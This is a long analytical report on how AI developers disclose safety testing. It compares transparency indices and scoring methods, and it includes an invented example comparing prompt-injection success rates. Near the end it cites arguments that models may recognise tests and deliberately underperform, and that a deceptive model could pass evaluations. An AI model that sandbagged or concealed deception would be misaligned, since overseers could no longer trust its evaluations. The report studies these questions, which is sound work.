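Each company did much worse on any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another test in the same report. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. A company could therefore improve by copying the others, or by describing all its tests as fully as its best-described one.

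The same comparison shows why a scorer shouldn't rely on a general impression of detail. In a 2025 table of seven developers' safety testing, the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's biology and chemistry disclosures for Opus 4 as highly detailed and OpenAI's for o3 as moderately detailed. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations over 16 pages, and OpenAI had reported four over four pages. But OpenAI's best-described test met 55 percent of the STREAM criteria, while Anthropic's met 48 percent.

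Some omissions changed what readers would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed readers that it had improved but didn't let them judge whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and had plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test.

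OpenAI's report contains a clearer example. On the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, which required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But OpenAI didn't explain that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

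None of the three companies gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have changed its conclusion about risk. The last omission is similar to the missing threshold in Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, so the average developer's reporting was probably worse. They have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. They also accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgments.

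### Near-zero marks for open-ended red teaming

In a separate score table from 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 3 percent for open-ended red teaming and gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI zero. Open-ended red teaming means looking for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Internal testing counted for 70 percent of the score and third-party testing for 30 percent. The institute considered the testers' expertise, time, resources and access, and whether the company had committed not to interfere with outside testers' findings.

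OpenAI got 10 percent for the expertise of its internal testers, which made up 30 percent of the internal part. It got another 10 percent for the resources, time and access it gave to outsiders, which made up 33 percent of the third-party part. It got nothing for anything else:

(0.70 × 0.30 × 10) + (0.30 × 0.33 × 10) = 3.1 percent

These figures probably measure companies' published safety frameworks rather than their system cards. The institute uses the same heading, "Risk Identification", to assess those frameworks in its 2026 edition. The 2025 criteria also suit a policy better than a test report, since a "commitment to non-interference" is a promise about future tests. The institute's other 2025 table, on the companies' testing, lists two rounds of expert red teaming on biological and chemical risks for Opus 4. A zero therefore probably means that Anthropic's framework had no procedure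 for finding unknown risks that met the criteria, not that Anthropic disclosed no red teaming when it released the model.

The other table, from the Future of Life Institute, is a better source on release documents. The institute found that Meta's model card for Llama 4 Maverick mentioned red teaming for weapons risks but gave no details or quantitative results. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1 had nothing on safety evaluations, and the institute found no relevant model card for xAI's Grok 3.

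### The 2026 grades for risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. Three of the six indicators in its risk assessment section cover the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities. The other three cover outside involvement through independent review of the company's evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

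A panel of seven experts assigned the grades, though not every expert graded every section. Each expert chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The grades cover the companies' conduct as well as their disclosures, so a C+ is not a measure of disclosure depth. The institute admits that it is hard to distinguish a company that tests poorly from one that tests well but publishes little.

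The findings behind the grades are more useful to a scorer than the grades themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran a human uplift trial for its flagship model in the index. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. The institute's 2025 table had listed one for Opus 4, so lack of know-how alone doesn't explain the omission. Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

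When outsiders tested a model, their independence was often in doubt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered testers payment, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers could publish freely. Readers should know about payment, even though it doesn't prove bias. The institute surveyed nine companies about evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties, and five answered. Someone scoring release documents can turn those questions into indicators without giving credit for the survey answers.

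The timing of tests also matters. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its external testing took place relative to internal use of the model, reporting that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A depth score should reward OpenAI for disclosing this unflattering fact, even if the panel disapproved of the practice.

The third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores outside involvement separately from results, so a developer that publishes only a list of risks and a table of results can get at most two of the five points for risk.

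### Few results on shared tests

Comparing developers would be easier if they all ran the same tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked whether the developers of seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had reported results on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. They had done so for only five of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 36 of 63 for nine benchmarks on general capabilities such as mathematics and coding.

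Only Anthropic reported more than two of the safety benchmarks, and only OpenAI reported StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. Both companies have since released newer models, so the count may have changed.

Developers rarely report safety results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare, but Stanford HAI doesn't conclude that they neglect testing, because they run internal evaluations and red teaming. They have some excuse for not reporting comparable fairness results, since a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. They have less excuse for jailbreaks, where the same test can apply to most chatbots.

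Developers can train their models against the public attacks in a shared benchmark, while real attackers move on to new ones, so a good score on a test from 2024 may show little about a model's defenses in late 2026. The best disclosure would include results from a shared test, so that models can be compared, along with results from a new attack that better reflects what real attackers do.

The result must also come from an actual attack. On the AILuminate benchmark, several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreak attempts. A developer that reports only the ordinary-use rating tells readers nothing about adversarial testing, so a scorer should give it no credit under that heading.

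### Two attack rates that look comparable

Suppose two developers each sell an agent that reads email and books travel. Both report how often prompt injection worked:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| What it counts | Successful attempts: 20 of 2,000 | Tasks with at least one success: 15 of 50 |
| Attempts | 50 on each of 40 tasks | Up to 100 on each task, stopping after a success |
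| Attackers | A fixed set of attacks that A wrote itself | Outside testers who adapted to the agent's responses |
| Product filters | On | Off |

The two headline figures have different denominators, so A's agent no longer appears 30 times safer once either figure is converted to match the other.

A's 20 successes could all have come from one task, or each from a different task. The share of tasks with at least one success is therefore between 1 in 40 (2.5 percent) and 20 in 40 (50 percent). A could have done much better or much worse than B on this measure, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

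More precisely, B's figure converts to a success rate of 0.3 to 0.4 percent per attempt. B's testers made 3,500 attempts on the 35 tasks where they never succeeded and between 15 and 1,500 on the other 15, so they had 15 successes in 3,515 to 5,000 attempts. That rate is less than half of A's, although B's testers could adapt and faced no filters. The comparison is still unfair to A, because B's testers stopped working on a task once they succeeded and might have had many more successes if they had continued.

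Each developer could fix most of this with a few sentences:

| Developer | What it should add |
|---|---|
| A | The number of tasks on which any attack worked, the result without filters, and whether it had trained the agent against the same attacks |
| B | The total number of attempts, the testers' expertise and hours, and the result with filters on |
| Both | The model version, what counted as a success, and the share of tasks on which an attack had worked after 1, 10 and 50 attempts |

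The shares after 1, 10 and 50 attempts would let readers choose the figure that matches their own risk. A company whose agent reads mail from strangers should look at the 50-attempt figure, because strangers can keep trying. B should also give a margin of error, because with only 50 tasks, its 30 percent could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction.

Even with all these additions, the two results wouldn't be fully comparable, because the attackers and tasks would still differ. A full comparison would require testing both developers' models with the same attacks or the same team of testers. Better disclosure would at least show a buyer that the 1 percent and 30 percent figures measure different things.

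### Grading an account of an attack

On the scale from 0 to 3, a general commitment to red teaming would score 0. A statement that testers attacked this model would score 1, as Meta's brief mention for Llama 4 Maverick does. Google's statement that red-team results for Gemini 4 Argon "satisfied required launch thresholds" would also score 1, because readers don't know the thresholds. A success rate, or a specific description of what went wrong, would raise the score to 2. Either headline figure in the invented example would score 2 on its own.

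To score a 3, a developer should report the result and enough context to judge how strong the attack was. A workable minimum is who attacked, how many attempts they made, which version and safeguards they faced, and what counted as a success. Requiring all seven items from the first table would probably leave almost no developers with a 3, and the scale would stop separating good accounts from mediocre ones.

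As with limitations, a scorer can choose the topics in advance, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection and help with weapons, and give each topic a single grade.

### When developers have good reason to withhold details

Some details of adversarial testing, such as a working jailbreak, would help an attacker. A breakdown of success rates by type of attack can also be risky, because it shows where the defenses are weakest before the developer has repaired them. Questions from a biological weapons test may themselves contain hazardous information. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory.

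These arguments justify withholding attacks and test questions, but not most of the context. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the testers were chemists, that they had a month, or that the developer paid them. Reporting the success rate after 50 attempts may reveal that trying repeatedly helps, but anyone with an account can find that out by trying. Access and safeguards are the most sensitive of the seven items, but a developer can usually report whether the filters were on without explaining how they work.

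Reed and colleagues suggest ways to disclose part of the sensitive information. A developer can publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. It can also show the full elicitation details to an independent third party, who then confirms publicly that the testers followed good practice. Staufer and colleagues suggest protecting evaluators' privacy by describing their backgrounds anonymously and as a group.

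Developers may also withhold elicitation details because those details are commercially valuable. This interest is legitimate, but it protects the company rather than the public, so a scorer should ask developers to say why they withheld the details.

A developer could use "security" as an excuse to hide a weak test. When a company withheld details as sensitive, Reed and colleagues gave credit for them in their comparison only if a third party had vouched for them. This rule is sensible, but evaluators disclose so little about how developers choose and pay them that an endorsement may just give readers a second organization to take on trust. A scorer should require the endorser's name, what it saw and its ties to the developer.

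Details withheld for a stated reason but without an endorsement are harder to score, so the scorer can publish a range. Counting them as zero would penalize a developer that is protecting the public, and leaving them out would let a developer raise its score by withholding whatever looks bad. A developer that discloses four of ten items, withholds three with a stated reason and doesn't mention the other three would score between 40 and 70 percent. The security argument for withholding a weakness is much weaker once the developer has fixed it, so the scorer can check later whether the details have been published and narrow the range.

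## Combining the scores and comparing developers and years

Scoring one release produces a separate grade for each topic, such as jailbreaks, invented facts or gender bias. To rank developers, or to find out whether they disclose more than they used to, a scorer usually combines the grades with a weighted mean:

composite = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A developer's composite score is the weighted average of its grades, with weights chosen by the scorer. Suppose developer P scores 3 for adversarial testing and 0 for both limitations and societal risk. With equal weights, P's composite is 1. If adversarial testing counts double, the composite is (2 × 3 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.5.

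### What a weighted mean assumes

Developer Q writes one vague sentence on each of the three subjects and scores 1 on all of them. With equal weights, Q's composite is 1, the same as P's, although P's readers learn how the model held up under attack and Q's readers learn almost nothing. The mean treats every step on the scale as the same size, so three vague mentions count as much as one full account. The grades only rank disclosures, so they can't justify treating the steps as equal. If the scorer valued a vague mention at 0.2, Q's composite would fall to 0.2 and P's would stay at 1.

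A weighted mean also lets detailed disclosure on one subject make up for no disclosure on another. That is reasonable if the composite measures how much a developer discloses in total, but it misleads a hospital that wants to know about bias and assumes from P's score that P discloses something on every subject.

With a geometric mean (multiply the n grades and take the nth root), a developer that discloses nothing on one subject scores zero overall. This is too severe for most current documents. Reuel and colleagues, who graded releases from 0 to 3 on seven social impacts, gave Meta, DeepSeek and Anthropic an average of 0 on the working conditions of data workers and moderators, so their geometric means would all be 0. OpenAI's would be 0.56, because its 17 releases earned a total of about four points on that subject. A milder rule is to keep the weighted mean but require at least a 1 on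 every subject before a developer can enter the top group.

Ordinal regression compares groups of documents using only the order of the grades, so it doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal. Reuel and colleagues used it to compare developers' own reports with third-party evaluations. Depending on the subject, the odds of a higher grade were 9 to 106 times lower for developers' reports than for third-party evaluations. Their conclusion that third parties report in more detail therefore doesn't depend on how far apart the grades are. The method works well for comparing two large groups, but less well for ranking developers with one or two releases each.

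### Four developers in three different orders

Choosing which subjects to include also means choosing weights, since a subject left out has a weight of zero. The table ranks four developers using averages published by Reuel and colleagues, with the subjects in each column weighted equally.

| Developer | All seven subjects | Without environmental and financial costs | Bias, sensitive content and unequal performance only |
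|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.18 (1st) | 0.90 (2nd) | 1.33 (1st) |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 (2nd) | 0.72 (3rd) | 0.93 (4th) |
| OpenAI | 0.74 (3rd) | 0.93 (1st) | 1.31 (2nd) |
| Anthropic | 0.51 (4th) | 0.67 (4th) | 1.07 (3rd) |

DeepSeek falls from second place to last because a third of its points come from the two cost subjects, where a developer can score a 1 just by naming its chips. OpenAI gets only a tenth of its points from those subjects. A climate researcher might reasonably prefer the order in the first column, and an employer buying a hiring tool might prefer the order in the last, but a single published ranking would not show either of them the other order.

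Some of the gaps are also too small to support a ranking. DeepSeek's average of 0.77 comes from 27 points on 35 grades (five releases, seven subjects). Two fewer points would lower it to 0.71 and put it behind OpenAI. In the third column, Meta's lead over OpenAI would disappear if one of Meta's grades were a point lower. Two people grading the same items in this study disagreed on about 15 percent of them, so a difference of one or two points could easily come from differences between graders.

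Other comparisons come out the same whatever weights are used. Meta scored at least as high as Anthropic on all seven subjects, so no set of weights can put Anthropic ahead. Google, which is not in the table, scored higher than both OpenAI and Anthropic on every subject. A scorer can state these results with more confidence than any difference between two composite scores.

The averages also mix old and new releases. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported bias evaluations well for its early language models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Meta's first place reflects several years of releases, so a buyer of its newest model may find much less reported about that model.

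The average for a period depends on which developers released something in it. Across all developers, the average rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, but one quarter had 22 releases and the other had 11, from a different mix of developers. Following the same developer from one release to the next, as in the Meta example, gives better evidence of a change in practice.

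### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index adds up

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main composite score with several years of results. For its third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes/no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

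| Company | Model | Total out of 100 | Points for risks, out of 5 | Who prepared the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 5 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 2 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 3 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 3 | Company |
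| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 1 | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | 0 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | Researchers |

The average is 40.69, which appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on the website. (One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the totals in the table produce the published average.)

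Because every indicator is worth one point, subjects with more indicators count for more. Data acquisition has 12 indicators and computing has 9, while risks, which include limitations in this edition, have 5. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, and OpenAI earned at most three. Most of the gap between their total scores therefore has little to do with limitations, societal risks or adversarial testing. OpenAI is seventh overall but ties for second on risks.

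IBM's 95 also reflects how thoroughly it answered the researchers. Wan and colleagues gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow that format. IBM did disclose information on six indicators that no other company satisfied, including the sources of its licensed data, but some of this information may appear only in the questionnaire.

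With only 13 companies, a single extreme score can create a difference between groups. Companies that had signed at least part of the EU's code of practice averaged 45, and the others averaged 34. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to 38, which removes most of the gap. The difference between business models remains large without IBM. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, or 59 without IBM, while the seven that also run consumer apps averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products on it.

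### Why the average went from 37 to 58 to 41

The index's average rose 21 points between October 2023 and May 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. In their abstract, Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a deterioration after earlier progress, but they later acknowledge that changes in the indicators, companies and reporting method may also have contributed. The scores of companies that appear in more than one edition help separate these causes.

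| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Average of the first six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all nine | – | 55 | 49 |
| Average of every company in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

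The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in how the researchers gathered evidence. They kept the same 100 indicators, but in 2023 they searched for public information, and in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. The reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. These reports are public, so the companies did become more open. But the improvement took only about half a year, and much of it came from answering a questionnaire, so it is weak evidence that release documents had improved.

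Most of the fall in 2025 came from scoring a different set of companies. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of 6 points. Five others, which had averaged about 63 in 2024, were no longer in the index, which accounts for about 3 points of the overall fall. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which accounts for the remaining 8 or 9 points.

A change in who wrote the reports also explains part of the 6-point fall. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers wrote those reports from public sources. Company-written reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and researcher-written ones averaged 25. This gap partly reflects the fact that companies that write reports also tend to be more open. On six indicators that require public material anyway, such as terms of use, they averaged 4.6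 points, compared with 3.5 for the rest. But on 59 percent of the indicators for resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points.

Leaving out Anthropic and Mistral, the other seven companies, which took part in the same way both times, averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. This small group may be unusually willing to disclose, and its average hides large changes at individual companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. A change in who wrote the reports can't explain Meta's and OpenAI's losses.

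A difference in scores between years might reflect a change in the indicators. Only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged in 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing a few of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the last stage of development. Others became easier to satisfy. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that has the figure.

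Comparing what the same company wrote on the same subject at different times gives the best evidence of changed practice. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and how it warns, suspends or bans users. Wan and colleagues found far less on enforcement in the o3 system card, and quote a line about the model refusing to generate certain images. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the categories of harmful behavior the company considered, but Meta published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI also stopped naming its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

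These examples show that some companies now disclose less about some subjects, but they don't show how many of each company's lost points this explains. Some lost points also reflect which model the researchers scored. Mistral lost the point for open weights because they scored Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025. A company can release both kinds of model, so this doesn't prove that Mistral had given up on open ones.

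Researchers could measure the trend more directly by scoring the 2024 evidence again with the 2025 indicators. For the nine companies scored in both years, that would take 900 decisions per scorer. Indicators on subjects that hardly existed in 2024, such as support for agent protocols, would need a separate count. Any difference on the other indicators would come from the companies' disclosures.

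The index has no 2026 figure, as Stanford CRFM's website lists the December 2025 paper as the latest. Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise in the next edition because the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the new indicators match the EU's template. The average could go up without any developer disclosing more about bias or red teaming. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has since reviewed how 13 organizations document the impacts of their models, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that a few leading organizations are working out what to share and that the rest often lag behind. This fits the wide spread of scores in the 2025 index, but the two reviews use different criteria, so their results can't be combined into one trend.

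### ARI's ranking of seven models

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ranked seven models in January 2025, in the same study in which it complained about undocumented model updates. The group's press release, *New Research Ranks AI Models by Transparency* (MacKenzie), describes 21 metrics in four areas: user-facing documentation, risk and safety, technical transparency, and evaluation and impact.

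Americans for Responsible Innovation scored Meta's Llama 3.2 highest, at 88.9 out of 100, and xAI's Grok-2 lowest, at 19.4. Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 62.5 and OpenAI's o1-preview 44.7. Scores were highest for user-facing documentation and lowest for technical transparency, which covers subjects such as architecture and training data. Gemini 1.5, the highest-scoring of the six closed models, scored 2 out of 4 on technical transparency, and the other five averaged less than 1.

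ARI suggests that established companies disclose more than startups, perhaps because a company with other income has less to lose by revealing how its model works. It also warns that seven models are too few to be sure. Llama 3.2 was the only model in the study with open weights, so its lead could come from Meta's size, from its decision to let others download and modify the model, or from both. In the 2025 index, Meta scored 31 and the startup AI21 Labs scored 66, so size alone does not reliably predict how much a company discloses.

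Neither the press release nor ARI's blog post lists the 21 metrics or their weights. "Risk and safety" and "evaluation and impact" presumably include red teaming and societal impact, but readers of these summaries can't tell how many points Grok-2 lost on those two topics, or whether limitations are scored under documentation or risk.

### Why xAI gets 14 in one ranking and about 80 percent in another

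In December 2025, xAI tied for last place in the Foundation Model Transparency Index with 14 points. That month, the *AI Transparency Atlas*, which uses language models to score public documentation, placed xAI among the leading companies with a score of about 80 percent.

The Atlas gives much more weight to safety than the index does, with 45 percent of the total for safety evaluation and critical risk. This difference can't explain xAI's higher score on the Atlas, because xAI earned none of the index's ten points for risks and measures to reduce them. If those ten indicators made up 45 percent of the index, xAI's total would fall from 14 to about 9.

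The more likely explanation is that the two projects looked at different models. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025, for which the Future of Life Institute had found no relevant model card. The Atlas reviewed documentation for Grok 4.1, in which xAI covered refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. xAI seems to have published considerably more about its later models. Two other studies of earlier releases also put the company at or near the bottom. ARI ranked Grok-2 last, and Reuel and colleagues gave xAI's three releases an average of 0 on all seven subjects.

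The projects also set different standards. Wan and colleagues ask for details that few companies publish, such as the cost of building the model, the largest government contracts for its use, and the code and prompts needed to repeat a risk evaluation. Most of the Atlas's questions are about subjects that a typical model card covers, such as inputs, outputs, version and release date. Its software also collects blog posts from a web search, so a developer might get credit for something another person wrote.

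Scoring Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 with both rubrics would show how much of the gap comes from changed practice and how much from different standards. For example, if Grok 4.1 scored 40 on the index, changed practice would account for 26 of the 66 points between the two figures, and different standards for the rest. Until someone does this, a reader can conclude that xAI published little about Grok 3 and more about Grok 4.1, but not that either figure is wrong.

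The same problem affects less extreme cases. Anthropic scores 11 points higher than OpenAI on the index, but OpenAI has the higher average in the data from Reuel and colleagues. Both rankings can be correct because the studies cover different material. The index covers one recent model from each company and 100 subjects, few of which concern society. Reuel and colleagues looked only at social impacts, in every release they found over several years.

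### What to publish beside a total

A scorer should publish the score for every item so that readers can see which comparisons depend on the weights. In the item scores that Wan and colleagues published, Anthropic satisfied 13 indicators that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI satisfied only two that Anthropic did not (on its bug bounty and on deleting users' data). OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two items were weighted extremely heavily. A modest change in the weights could put Amazon ahead of Google, however, because Google satisfied ten indicators that Amazon missed and Amazon satisfied eight that Google missed.

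The weights also need to be public, along with the reasons for them. In the Atlas, a description of the training data is worth 7 points, a report on jailbreaks is worth 4, and red-team results are worth 1. Such weights affect both the ranking and the Atlas's list of the largest gaps in documentation, which adds up the points that all models lost on each item. Deception comes first, with 148 points lost. Red-team results could never top that list, because even if all 50 models lacked them, the total loss would be only 50 points. Counting how many developers omitted each item would avoid this problem, because the count doesn't use the weights.

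A sensible default for combining limitations, societal risk and adversarial testing into one score is to average the topics within each subject, then weight the three subjects equally. This prevents a subject from gaining weight just because the rubric divides it into more topics. The scorer can also publish a spreadsheet where readers enter their own weights.

Every total should come with a measure of uncertainty. In the 2025 index, two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They disagreed on 138, or about 11 per company, and settled these by discussion. After companies saw their initial scores and could respond, totals rose by an average of 9.7 points, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Some of the increase came from corrections and some from new disclosures. The average increase is much larger than the two-point gap between Google and Amazon, so ranking one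 above the other implies more precision than the method has.

A scorer can express this uncertainty as a range by recalculating the composite several thousand times. Each time, the scorer replaces a share of the grades with ones a second person might plausibly have given, and picks random weights within preset limits, such as 20 to 50 percent for each subject. The scorer can then report the range that contains 90 percent of the results next to the total. The same calculation gives each developer a range of ranks. The three columns of the table above already show that Meta ranks first or second of the four, OpenAI first to third, DeepSeek second to fourth, and Anthropic third or fourth.

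An entry for an invented developer might read: "Limitations 2.1, societal risk 0.9, adversarial testing 2.4. Composite 1.8 (1.5 to 2.0), rank 2 to 5 of 12." A buyer can see that this developer discloses little about societal risk, which the composite alone would hide, and that its documents are probably neither the best nor among the worst. If the scorer repeats the exercise a year later, entries for developers that appear in both years should also give a composite based only on the items that haven't changed.

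## Checking whether a high score reflects sound evidence

A range around a composite score shows how much the result depends on the scorer and the weights. It doesn't establish construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. A depth score is meant to measure how much readers can learn and check. A hospital that picks the developer with the highest score may take it as proof of careful testing, but that conclusion holds only if developers that report well also test well.

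### Three accounts of a phishing test

Suppose three developers each test whether their chatbot will help criminals write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords.

| What the developer publishes | What happened | Depth grade |
|---|---|---|
| The testers, model version, filters, criterion for success and result: the model refused 498 of 500 requests, all of which asked openly for a phishing email. | As described. Nobody tried to disguise a request. | 3 |
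| "Outside experts attacked the model and found no serious problems." | Six specialists spent two months adapting their attacks to the model's replies. | 1 |
| The testers, model version, filters, criterion for success and result: 1 percent of 2,000 attacks succeeded. | A software error recorded most successful attacks as refusals. The true rate was 12 percent. | 3 |

The second developer has the best evidence but the lowest grade. The first developer's 3 is still correct as a measure of disclosure, because a specialist can see from the account that the test was weak, though someone who sees only the grade can't.

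How much a passed test should reassure a buyer depends on how often an unsafe model would also pass:

odds of safety after the test = odds before × (chance that a safe model passes ÷ chance that an unsafe model passes)

Suppose the buyer is 80 percent confident that a chatbot is safe in this respect, and that a safe model passes either test 95 percent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass the test with open requests 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the buyer's confidence only to 81 percent. If an unsafe model would withstand the two-month attack 10 percent of the time, a pass on that test raises confidence from 80 to 97 percent.

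Real documents contain milder versions of all three cases. ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, tests whether models can spot errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Its method is public, but *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that a would-be attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a good score measures.

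The summary of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card is an example of the second case. In its one sentence on METR's outside alignment testing, Anthropic reports that the findings were "consistent with this assessment". On its own, that sentence would score 1 whether METR had spent a day or a month on the work.

Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it in June 2026. The original version mislabeled Fable as Mythos in some charts and gave the wrong effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. These errors were small, but a scorer would probably have given the card the same grades before and after the correction.

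In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist applied similar reasoning to the Claude 4 card, suggesting that a company would publish much the same card if it had released a deceptive model after wrongly concluding that it had checked enough. The blogger strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but based very little of that doubt on evidence in the card. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, likewise argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim, partly because models probably recognize when they are being tested and might deliberately underperform. According to the post, METR broadly agrees with the developers that the assessments are reliable, but is less certain.

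### The missing step from result to conclusion

A result supports a safety conclusion only if the developer explains what result would have indicated danger, and why. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually published results without this explanation.

| Test | Published result | Company's conclusion | What readers still needed |
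|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, biology | Near the ceiling on one of four tests, and level with or above human experts on the other three | The models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. | How the scores translate into help for a novice |
| OpenAI Deep Research, hacking | 70 percent on professional-level challenges | The model doesn't "sufficiently succeed" at them. | What percentage would be sufficient |
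| Claude Opus 4, hacking | "Generally higher performance" on three simulated networks than Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of them | Anthropic ruled out dangerous capabilities. | The actual scores, and why they were reassuring |

The 70 percent figure would earn at least a 2 for depth, but readers can't tell from it whether the model is dangerous. Reed and colleagues found the same gap when they applied the STREAM standard. A rubric can cover this gap with a separate indicator: "The developer states what result would have changed its conclusion, and why."

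The results may also be too low, because companies often don't get the best performance out of their models. In one example from Stein-Perlman, Meta's model scored 5 percent on a set of cybersecurity tests, but other researchers repeated the tests with better methods and got 100 percent. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta was wrong to think its tests showed that. Google DeepMind raised a score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these examples, since companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. But they show that a threshold means little unless the developer also explains how hard it tried to get the model to reach it.

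### A threshold that may have been impossible to reach

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections, called ASL-3, against its use in making biological and similar weapons. The company said it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. It released the less capable Sonnet 4 without those protections because, it said, that model "remained below the thresholds of concern".

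One of the tests measured how much the models helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic gave a baseline of 25 percent for people who had only the internet, and set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125 percent. If scores couldn't exceed 100 percent, no model could have crossed the threshold. If scores could go higher, the threshold might have been reasonable, but Anthropic published neither the range nor the scoring rubric. Ho and Berg accept that parts of a rubric could help an attacker, but a maximum score is unlikely to.

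Stein-Perlman called the threshold absurd. Forum readers replied to the post, but none presented their reply as a company's answer. One reader defended high thresholds, arguing that existing tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a good score overstates how useful a model would be in practice. But the reader could not see why, on that view, Opus 4 would count as potentially dangerous and Sonnet 4 would not.

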